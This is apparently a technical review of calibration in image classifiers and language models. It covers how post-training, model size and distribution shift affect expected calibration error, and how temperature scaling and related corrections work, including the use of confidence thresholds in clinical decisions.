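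(Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options of each question, but the figures look like top-label ones. For a model that is always certain and wrong 42% of the time, an average over all four options would be about 0.21, half of what they report for Gemma 3 4B.)

The base models' figures can't support any claim about model size. Most of the accuracies in the study are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test of 285 questions, or five per subject. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of roughly 0.04 or 0.05.

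Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. To test whether the template caused the poor calibration, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the post-trained models without it. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the template and 0.220 with it, so most of the increase came from post-training.

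Müller and colleagues studied how the probabilities change in up to 20 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions on facts, arithmetic and expert-level science. In many post-trained models, one answer letter received nearly all the probability on almost every question. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering fell into two groups. In gpt-oss and Magistral, the reasoning settled on one option early, and the final probabilities were as extreme as those of other post-trained models. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the reasoning weighed several options, and calibration was similar to or better than that of the base models. The groups divided by developer, not by model size. Müller and colleagues suspect the training pipeline, but could not test this because they had no access to the developers' training configurations.

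Other studies found exceptions to the general pattern:

- *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their post-trained versions at recognizing what a user wants. Five became worse calibrated and three better. In two of those three, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, post-training roughly halved the ECE.
- *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-training lowered ECE in Qwen3 models of every size it tested.
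- Mistral models escaped the extreme probabilities in the tests by Müller and colleagues. But in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), the post-trained Mistral and Llama 2 models were "anti-calibrated" on multiple choice, while most other models did well.

The results for Qwen3 contradict those of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found a large increase in ECE in the same family, possibly because the studies obtained answers differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the probabilities immediately after the question, before the model could reason, which may be where post-trained Qwen3 models do worst. The intent test used the probability of the whole generated label as confidence, which can behave differently from the probability of a single letter. Each developer also combines post-training methods differently, so it's not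 surprising that the effect varies. Most of the evidence still points to worse calibration after post-training, and the increases in ECE tend to be large.

The base model often retains the information needed to correct the post-trained model's probabilities. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a base model's confidence as a reference for adjusting that of a post-trained model, without labelled answers. The reference can be a much smaller model from a different company. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the reference, the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

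### Two medical tests

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested post-trained models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening or treatment. Questions were typically about the side or type of a tumor. The models chose among fixed options, and their confidence was calculated from token probabilities. The last column is average confidence minus accuracy, so a negative number means underconfidence.

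| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence − accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.5% | 0.238 | +0.114 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.1% | 0.045 | +0.023 |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.9% | 0.156 | −0.007 |
| MedGemma 27B | 93.7% | 0.193 | −0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 0.186 | −0.186 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 0.123 | −0.123 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 0.039 | +0.038 |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.2% | 0.059 | +0.059 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.1% | 0.083 | −0.066 |

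Saukkoriipi and colleagues note that smaller models generally had larger calibration errors, but not within every family. The larger model was better calibrated in the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Finnish-language Poro 2 families, though they tested Poro 2 on fewer questions. In MedGemma and Qwen3, the larger model was worse calibrated because it was underconfident, as some recent image classifiers are. Its ECE therefore rose for a different reason than in the networks of 2017, which were overconfident.

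Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both 70-billion-parameter models from the same developer, have nearly the same accuracy, but Llama 3.1's ECE is three times as high, a difference that size can't explain. Llama 3.3 isn't clearly safer, despite its lower ECE. Llama 3.1 was underconfident, with an average confidence of about 83%, which implies 17 errors per 100 questions, when it made four. Llama 3.3 was overconfident, with an average confidence of almost 99%, which implies about one error per 100, when it made five. A clinician who trusted these confidence scores would check far more of Llama 3.1's answers than necessary and far too few of Llama 3.3's.

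Model size made no consistent difference to calibration on medical images either. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested three families of vision-language models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on questions about X-rays and other scans. To compare sizes, they generated 20 answers to each question and used the agreement among them as the confidence, rather than a token probability or a stated confidence. Their main measure was the adaptive calibration error, here essentially an ECE with equal-mass bins.

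All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. From the smallest Qwen3-VL model to the largest, accuracy rose from 56% to 65%, but average confidence rose from 86% to 95%, so the gap did not narrow. Byun and colleagues made 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven, and calibration error rose by 0.012 on average. The comparisons are not independent, since they come from only five pairs of models, each tested on three groupings of the questions. The largest InternVL3 model was also less accurate than the middle one.

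### Confidence stated in words

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven post-trained models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to give an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows results for two of the three model families on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The last column gives AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

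| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |

ECE fell steeply as model size increased, apart from a small rise between the second and third Qwen models. Stated confidence hardly changed, with a median between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both of Shen's benchmarks, even models that were right only a quarter of the time. Calibration improved because accuracy rose towards the high confidence that the models stated regardless of their accuracy. On TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are popular misconceptions, accuracy was lower and ECE correspondingly higher.

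If a model's confidence changes little with difficulty, its calibration depends on how hard the test is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in eleven models, including several large commercial ones. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have long known the same "hard-easy effect" in people. It arises whenever confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. The same test is easier for a larger model, so its overconfidence shrinks and may eventually turn into underconfidence.

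Stated confidence is not always constant, however. In one test, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. They took the true probabilities from US life tables. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 48.4% at an average confidence of 59.9%, and the 70-billion version scored 53.5% at 72.0%. Confidence grew more than accuracy, and ECE rose from 0.142 to 0.185. Models trained to reason had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models, and difficulty affected them far less.

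The confidence a model states also depends on factors unrelated to whether the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models the same answer twice, once as the model's own reply and once as a suggestion from the user, and asked them to rate their confidence in it each time. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, and ratings in words were 27 points higher.

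Temperature scaling, which corrected the token probabilities of Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF models, can fail on stated confidences. Shen converts a stated confidence c into a logit, log(c / (1 − c)), and divides it by T. The division doesn't change the logit's sign, so any confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5. If a model always states more than 50% but is right less than half the time, temperature scaling can't lower its ECE below 0.5 minus its accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B was right 26.4% of the time on ARC-Challenge, so the lowest possible ECE was 0.236, and the best temperature reached 0.240. Platt scaling, which can also shift the logit, lowered the ECE to 0.070.

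A correction fitted on one task may not suit another. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best temperature T was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

### Better calibration without better discrimination

Gemma 3 12B has an ECE of 0.068 in Shen's test, about a tenth of the smallest Gemma model's. But its AUROC is 0.509, barely better than chance, so its stated confidence is almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

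A trend in ECE can't show whether larger models are better at separating correct answers from mistakes. Suppose models of three sizes all state 90% confidence for every answer and are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their ECEs are 0.40, 0.20 and 0, but the AUROC is 0.5 for all three. Platt scaling can also lower ECE without improving discrimination. It reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 1B from 0.687 to 0.030 but left the AUROC at 0.516, because shifting and stretching the logits doesn't change the order of the answers.

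Larger models discriminate better in some cases. The AUROC of the Qwen2.5 models rose with size from 0.522 to 0.655, which is still modest. Kadavath and colleagues had their base models judge whether a proposed answer was true and took the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Answers with a probability above 0.5 were right more often than answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

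The Brier scores reported by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues allow a rough check on token probabilities. A model whose confidence always equalled its accuracy a would score a(1 − a), and a model can only beat this score if its confidence varies usefully between questions. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B beat it by 27% and the 70B version by 36%. The improvement was 22% for the smaller Qwen3 model and 25% for the larger one, and 21% and 28% for the two Gemma 3 models. The larger model beat this score by more in each family, but the test was so small that the differences are uncertain. After post-training, both Gemma models and Qwen3 4B did worse than constant confidence would have. Their probabilities may still rank answers usefully, but they can't be read as the chance that an answer is correct.

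### Calibration of generated text

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied a related property of models that write whole passages. A model's entropy is the average negative log probability it gives to its own text, and its log loss is the same average over human-written text. If the two are equal, the model is as uncertain as it should be. Cao and colleagues measured the difference in base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

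The models' entropy was too high and grew as the text got longer. For encyclopedia articles and stories, the error was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.05, so a model ten times as large had an error only about 11% smaller. For computer code the power was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size roughly halved the error. Cao and colleagues trace the error to rare tokens. A model occasionally generates a token that appeared only once or twice in its training data, and this unfamiliar context makes the rest of the text less predictable. Ordinary text contains more rare words than code does, and a larger training set always adds new ones.

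Drift in generated text is a different quantity from a classifier's calibration error. Generated text has no fixed set of classes and no right answer to compare with a confidence, and much of the error builds up because the model takes its own output as input. A model can give reliable probabilities to four lettered options and still drift over a passage of 1,000 tokens.

### Why the trend differs from that of 2017

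ECE rose with depth and width in the image networks of 2017, but it does not rise with size in base language models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* provides the most extensive evidence, reporting over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with confidence measured as agreement among 50 sampled answers. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at nearly every size, including below 1 billion parameters, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found that the calibration of token probabilities improved with size, and neither study found that larger models were worse calibrated.

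The most likely reason is that a language model has little opportunity to memorize its training data, because pretraining makes few passes over an enormous body of text. The 2017 networks, by contrast, were trained on the same 45,000 images hundreds of times. The experiments on repeated and fresh images suggest this explanation, but they don't prove that it holds for text.

Post-training adds a cause of overconfidence that the image networks did not have. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7 on a group of two-option questions, and A is right 70% of the time. That probability minimizes NLL. If training instead gives the model one point for each right answer, picking A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points per question, while always picking A earns 0.70. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1,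 even though A is wrong 30% of the time. Real post-training usually rewards what people prefer and penalizes large departures from the base model, so the push is weaker but in the same direction.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests this explanation on a small scale, using three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The version trained to imitate example responses with the usual cross-entropy loss stayed fairly well calibrated. The version then trained further with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, was significantly miscalibrated. The test covers only one model, and the exceptions among the Qwen models show that the outcome depends on details developers rarely publish.

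The same work found that reasoning before answering can produce the opposite error, underconfidence. This happened when base models wrote out their steps on school mathematics problems. The most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but many of the attempts reached different answers, so the level of agreement understated the models' accuracy. When the models had to answer immediately, they were less accurate but well calibrated.

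## Calibration when the data change

A good calibration result holds only for data like those in the test set. In use, a classifier may have to classify pictures from another camera, patients from another hospital or scenes in weather absent from its training data. Accuracy and confidence usually both fall under such a distribution shift, but confidence falls less, partly because training never penalized the network for being confident about the new kind of input.

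If the gap is average confidence minus accuracy, then

gap after the shift = gap before + (fall in accuracy − fall in confidence).

Suppose a network is 80% accurate on ordinary pictures, with an average confidence of 82%. On blurred pictures, its accuracy falls to 55% but its confidence falls only to 68%. The gap between them grows from 2 percentage points to 13, although the network has not changed.

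### Three shifted versions of ImageNet

Most of the evidence comes from test sets derived from ImageNet. ImageNet-C contains ordinary ImageNet pictures with synthetic corruptions such as blur, fog, pixelation and compression, each at five severities. ImageNet-V2 is a new sample of 10,000 pictures collected by closely following the original procedure. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that people can recognize, chosen because a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer residual network) got them wrong.

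ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and similar networks probably make some of the same mistakes. Poor calibration on ImageNet-A is therefore weak evidence that older networks in general perform badly on hard photographs.

### The first large comparison

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of obtaining probabilities from the same kind of network. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested both on 16 types of corruption at five severities. Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as severity increased.

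The table shows how ECE varied over the corrupted versions of ImageNet. A quarter of the values lie below the lower quartile, and a quarter lie above the upper quartile. Dropout here means switching off random units and averaging many predictions. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks, each trained from a different random start.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
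|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Good calibration on ordinary data did not guarantee good calibration under shift. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile (0.022 against 0.031) but a higher one at the upper quartile (0.180 against 0.110).

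An ensemble has an advantage on unfamiliar inputs because its members can disagree. Suppose five networks classify a blurred animal. Three give "cat" a probability of 0.95 and two give it 0.05. Each is 95% confident in its own answer, but their average probability for "cat" is only 0.59. A single temperature can't lower confidence only on inputs like this one, because it applies the same scaling to every input.

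An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many parameters as one network, so Ovadia and colleagues checked whether size alone explained its advantage. They doubled the number of filters in the CIFAR-10 network. Under medium to strong corruption, the wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original. This tests size directly, but only for one doubling of width in a small network trained from scratch.

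### Larger networks under corruption

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested their much larger collection of networks on ImageNet-C. In most families, the larger networks had been slightly worse calibrated than the smaller ones on ordinary ImageNet pictures. As the corruption became more severe, this trend reversed for most families. The reversal was clearest after temperature scaling, with T fitted on a fifth of the ordinary validation pictures.

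The likely reason is that larger networks lose less accuracy. In this invented example, confidence falls by two thirds as much as accuracy in both networks, and all the calibration error is overconfidence:

| Network | Pictures | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 76% | 77% | 0.01 |
| Large | Ordinary | 84% | 86% | 0.02 |
| Small | Corrupted | 34% | 49% | 0.15 |
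| Large | Corrupted | 60% | 70% | 0.10 |

The large network is no better at detecting that the images have changed. It is less overconfident only because its accuracy falls by 24 points, compared with 42 for the small network.

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the reversal, because it adds at most about 0.02 to these ECEs and adds nearly the same amount at any accuracy between 30% and 70%.

In the three best families, ECE changed much less than the error rate as corruption increased. Minderer and colleagues therefore argue that for some recent families, the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice than the loss of calibration. They also found that accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated on naturally shifted images, including ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. If no other network beat a given network on both measures on ordinary ImageNet, none did on the shifted sets either.

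The 2021 result seems to conflict with the 2019 result because the two studies compared different things. The 2019 study kept the architecture the same and varied the method for obtaining probabilities, whereas the 2021 study varied the networks themselves. A correction fitted to ordinary data can improve calibration on such data without making a network more robust, but a better network may improve both calibration and robustness.

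Later evidence on size is mixed. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a study by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and larger pretraining datasets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration under shift. By contrast, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* reports that calibration declined with size among networks trained from scratch, in tests that included changes of scanner, hospital and location. The six networks in that comparison come from five designs, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

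Pretraining could explain why these results differ. Most of the networks in the 2021 survey were pretrained on very large image collections, which may let larger networks learn features that remain useful when images are corrupted. A larger network trained from scratch on a small dataset lacks this advantage. None of these studies varied both size and pretraining under distribution shift, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

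### When two errors cancel

Hekler and colleagues tested their three newer, underconfident networks and three older ones on 19 types of corruption, on ImageNet-V2 and on ImageNet-A. As corruption became more severe, the older networks' ECE rose, but the newer networks' ECE fell even though those networks made more mistakes. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones.

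The same shift can reduce one network's calibration error and increase another's, as the formula for the gap shows. Suppose a shift lowers accuracy by ten points and confidence by seven in two networks, moving both three points towards overconfidence. The first starts underconfident, with 86% accuracy and 77% confidence, and ends with 76% and 70%, so its error falls from nine points to six. The second starts overconfident, with 80% accuracy and 84% confidence, and ends with 70% and 77%, so its error rises from four points to seven.

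ECE therefore fell partly because errors cancelled out. The newer networks' probabilities had been too low, and the shift brought accuracy down closer to them without making the networks better at judging their own predictions. A stronger shift can make a network overconfident, as happened slightly to some of the newer networks. ConvNeXt, which had been underconfident by a large margin, stayed underconfident even under severe corruption.

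Cancellation explains only part of the newer networks' advantage. They had a more favorable starting point, but the reliability diagrams showed that they also moved less towards overconfidence than the older networks did.

These results also weaken the hope, expressed by Minderer and colleagues in 2021, that good calibration on ordinary data generally carries over to unexpected data. Before any correction, the newer networks had higher ECEs on ordinary ImageNet, but their calibration held up better under the shift. Anyone who had chosen a network for its low ECE on ordinary ImageNet would have picked an older one, whose calibration then deteriorated.

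### Why recalibration can backfire

Temperature scaling fits T to ordinary data and then applies the same T to every picture. If the network is overconfident, this lowers its confidence on all pictures, including shifted ones. Overconfidence is usually worse on shifted pictures, so the correction there is in the right direction but too small. If the network is underconfident, scaling raises its confidence on all pictures, which removes the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift.

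Suppose a two-class network is right 77% of the time when its confidence is 70%. A temperature of 0.7 corrects this by raising the confidence to 77%. Under heavy corruption, the same predictions might be right only 66% of the time. The uncorrected confidence would then be four points too high, and the corrected confidence would be 11 points too high.

This seems to have happened to EVA, one of the newer networks. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, and the three more flexible corrections that Hekler and colleagues tried also raised it. Correction raised EVA's ECE even on ImageNet-V2, a much milder shift. ConvNeXt benefited from correction on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A, while the older ResNet and Vision Transformer benefited on both.

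Even so, the newer networks had lower ECEs than the older ones after correction, including under severe shift. Correction left EVA worse calibrated than its own uncorrected probabilities, but that does not make an older network the safer choice.

Recalibration can also fail outside image classification. Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements and simulated a shift by replacing some input values with random ones. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and also worsened the Brier score. A temperature slightly below 1 would explain this.

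When a network is already calibrated on ordinary data, T is close to 1 and temperature scaling changes almost nothing. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures, training only a new final layer for each. They added synthetic clouds at five severities. By severity 3, average accuracy had fallen from 84% to 34%. At that severity, the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. As severity increased, confidence also became less useful for spotting mistakes, until discarding the least confident tenth of the predictions barely improved accuracy.

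One remedy is to make the network less confident than ordinary data would justify. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* tested a simple version of this by adding pictures of unrelated textures to the data used to fit T, with target labels that give every class equal probability. Calibration under shift improved on all eight tasks, even for mammograms and microscope slides, which look nothing like the textures. Training with both label smoothing and a penalty on concentrated probabilities had a similar effect, and halved the ECE under shift on two tasks.

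Both methods often made calibration on ordinary data worse. This is expected if they work mainly by lowering confidence, because confidence that matches the lower accuracy on shifted data is too low for ordinary data. For ensembles, which are already less confident on unfamiliar inputs, adding the textures often worsened calibration on shifted data too. The same study found that applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better.

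### From corrupted pictures to a real deployment

Synthetic corruption lets researchers control the type and strength of a shift without changing the correct labels. The most consistent result is that accuracy fell faster than confidence on both corrupted photographs and corrupted satellite pictures. The size of the change is much harder to generalize. In the satellite tests, average accuracy at severity 3 was 66% under motion blur, 34% under cloud and 15% under sensor noise, so "severity 3" has no fixed meaning across types of corruption.

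Calibration rankings are also unreliable when the data change. Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, was the best calibrated encoder at cloud severity 3, with an ECE of 0.09, but under motion blur the much larger ViT-L/16 was clearly better, with an ECE of 0.04 against Swin-Tiny's 0.09. Lehmann and colleagues also found almost no agreement between the ECE rankings on clear pictures and at cloud severity 3 (a Kendall coefficient of 0.07).

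Part of that disagreement may be noise. Three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 pictures, and with 15 bins even a perfectly calibrated classifier could have an ECE of 0.02 or more on each. The encoders' average ECEs on clear pictures were between 0.03 and 0.04, so their order there may have meant little. The rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5, where the errors were far larger, agreed well (0.72).

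A pattern found on ImageNet may not hold on another task. When Hekler and colleagues trained ConvNeXt and BEiT further on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test pictures, ECE rose with the error rate, as it does in older networks. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from the training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures, rather than from the architecture. The extra training may also have removed the initial underconfidence, leaving nothing to offset the effect of the shift.

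ImageNet-C doesn't cover some real shifts, so a network could withstand all of its corruptions and still be miscalibrated under those shifts. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another, even if sick patients' scans look the same at both hospitals and healthy patients' scans do too. Suppose a classifier is calibrated at a hospital where half of the patients are sick, and it gives a scan an 80% probability of disease, or odds of 4 to 1. At a hospital where only 10% are sick, the odds before seeing the scan are 1 to 9 instead of even, so the correct odds for the same scan are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

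Tests on corrupted data can therefore expose a fragile classifier, but they can't show how well calibrated it will be in a particular hospital or satellite. Measuring that requires labelled cases from the place where the classifier will be used. With 500 cases and an accuracy near 80%, the average gap between confidence and accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points. That is small enough to detect the large errors in the satellite tests, but not a difference of one percentage point between two sizes of network.

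## Using classifier probabilities in practice

How much miscalibration matters depends on what people do with the probabilities. Suppose a clinic can either accept a classifier's diagnosis or send the case to a physician. A review costs 1, and an accepted error costs 10. If the diagnosis is right with probability c, accepting it costs 10(1 − c) on average, which is cheaper than a review only when c is above 0.90. For other costs, the threshold is

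1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error),

assuming that the review always finds the right answer.

Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.95 on a group of cases, but it is right on only 80% of them. A confidence of 0.95 implies an average cost of 0.5 per case, so the clinic accepts them all. The actual average is 2, twice the price of a review. Underconfidence wastes money too. If confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 97%, the clinic pays 1 for each review when accepting the diagnosis would have cost 0.3 on average. But with these costs, overconfidence can do far more harm, because accepting a case can cost up to 9 more than reviewing it, while a needless review wastes at most 1.

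Miscalibration does harm only when it puts cases on the wrong side of the decision threshold. If predictions made with 0.99 confidence are correct 93% of the time, accepting them is still the better choice at any threshold below 0.93. ECE does not measure how many cases end up on the wrong side.

A threshold chosen to meet a target error rate can accept cases that a threshold based on costs would send for review. Suppose a clinic wants at most 10% errors among accepted cases, and accepts 80 cases with 95% accuracy and 20 with 75%. The average error rate is 9%, so the clinic meets its target. But if an error costs 10 and a review costs 1, the 20 cases with 75% accuracy have an expected cost of 2.5 each, more than a review.

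### Fitting a temperature

A clinic with an overconfident classifier can often correct the probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling takes four steps:

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training, and split them into two sets.
2. Run the classifier on both sets and store the logits.
3. On the first set, find the T that gives the lowest NLL when it divides all the logits.
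4. On the second set, apply this T and check the results.

The cases used to fit a correction should resemble those the classifier will be used on, because the correction can fail when the data change. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used 5,000 images to fit the temperature T and another 10,000 to test it.

Suppose the first set contains 100 cases that all have logits of 4, 2 and 0. The first class is correct in 67 of them, the second in 24 and the third in 9.

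| T | Probabilities | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.89 |

The best temperature T is about 2, which makes the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 5, a prediction should be accepted without review only when its confidence is above 0.80. The correction lowers confidence from 0.87 to 0.67, so these cases now go to review, which costs 1 per case, whereas accepting them would cost 1.65 on average. In a real dataset the logits vary from case to case, so a single T is a compromise.

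A computer can fit T easily. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the NLL has a single minimum if the classifier makes at least one mistake on the fitting set. Guo and colleagues found it in about ten iterations, which take a fraction of a second. The method also works for services that return probabilities but no logits, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. For T = 2, the power is 1/2, so 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 become their square roots, about 0.93, 0.34 and 0.13. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 again.

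Fitting T fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the fitting set, because the NLL then keeps falling as T approaches zero, where every prediction has a confidence of 1. This is a real danger with small sets, since a classifier that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 cases. Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies, forbidding values of T below 1 or regularizing the fit slightly. The first would also prevent T from correcting an underconfident classifier, so it doesn't suit some newer image networks.

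### Temperature scaling and its rivals in 2017

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several other corrections. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100 for the 110-layer ResNet and the much smaller LeNet.

| Correction | ResNet ECE | ResNet error | ResNet NLL | LeNet ECE | LeNet error | LeNet NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 27.8% | 1.50 | 4.9% | 44.9% | 1.66 |
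| Temperature scaling | 1.3% | 27.8% | 1.04 | 2.0% | 44.9% | 1.66 |
| Vector scaling | 1.3% | 27.8% | 1.05 | 2.1% | 45.5% | 1.66 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.5% | 38.8% | 2.56 | 13.2% | 52.4% | 2.14 |
| Histogram binning | 2.7% | 34.8% | 1.44 | 6.5% | 54.1% | 2.26 |
| Isotonic regression | 5.0% | 28.4% | 1.21 | 2.4% | 45.8% | 1.82 |

The larger network had the higher ECE before recalibration and the lower ECE after it. The final difference in ECE is small, since sampling noise alone would produce an ECE of roughly 1% on this test set, but the difference in NLL is large. Anyone with 5,000 labelled images for recalibration would have had no reason to choose LeNet for its probabilities.

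Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and adds a constant to each logit. Matrix scaling lets each corrected logit depend on all the original ones. With 100 classes, vector scaling fits 200 numbers and matrix scaling fits 10,100, which is far too many for 5,000 pictures. On ImageNet, where it has about a million numbers to fit, matrix scaling did not converge. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, it worked almost as well as temperature scaling (an ECE of 1.0% against 0.8% for the same ResNet). Vector scaling ended up with nearly equal multipliers for all classes, so its extra parameters made little difference.

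Histogram binning sorts held-out predictions into bins and replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. Isotonic regression also fits a step function, but it learns the positions of the steps from the data, and the corrected probability never falls as the original one rises. Guo and colleagues applied both methods to each class separately and then took the class with the highest corrected probability, which can differ from the original prediction. On ImageNet, histogram binning raised the error of a 152-layer ResNet from 22.3% to 48.1%. The fitting set had only about 25 images of each class, which probably made the corrections very rough.

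Histogram binning need not reduce accuracy. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, kept the network's predicted class and applied histogram binning only to its confidence. On CIFAR-100, this gave a 32-layer ResNet an ECE of 1.27%, against 1.35% with temperature scaling, and the results on their three other datasets were similarly close. But histogram binning needed more held-out data. With 15 bins, it also produces at most 15 different confidences, and used this way it doesn't correct the probabilities of the other classes.

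### What newer methods add

Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes a prediction. A more flexible method must therefore either be nonlinear or risk changing some predictions. Several newer methods choose a temperature for each input with a small neural network, and another averages the results of several temperatures. Regularization has also made matrix scaling competitive with temperature scaling. Even in simple cases the best correction is generally nonlinear, and Mattei and Loureiro consider it an open question why a single temperature works so well.

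Another improvement is to fit T to all the annotators' labels instead of only the majority label. Suppose ten dermatologists examine each of many similar photographs, and seven of the ten call each lesion malignant. Datasets usually record only the majority label, so fitting T to these photographs pushes the probability of "malignant" towards 1, although three in ten dermatologists disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in simulated data with one group of ambiguous cases. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE measured against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE measured against individual annotators' labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the best T was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full distribution of people's answers.

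The simplest remedy is to fit the temperature T to one randomly chosen annotator's label for each case, which worked as well as fitting it to the full distribution of labels on all four benchmarks tested. Whether annotators' labels are the right target depends on the use. If a biopsy will settle the diagnosis, the probabilities should match biopsy results rather than dermatologists' opinions.

### What temperature scaling cannot do

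Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes for each input, so a classifier that confuses two diseases will still confuse them afterwards. With more than two classes, however, scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose one input has logits of 3, 2 and −10 and another has 3, 1.2 and 1.2. At T = 1 the second has the higher confidence (0.75 against 0.73), but at T = 2 the first does (0.62 against 0.55). A clinic that reviews its least confident cases may therefore review slightly different ones after recalibration.

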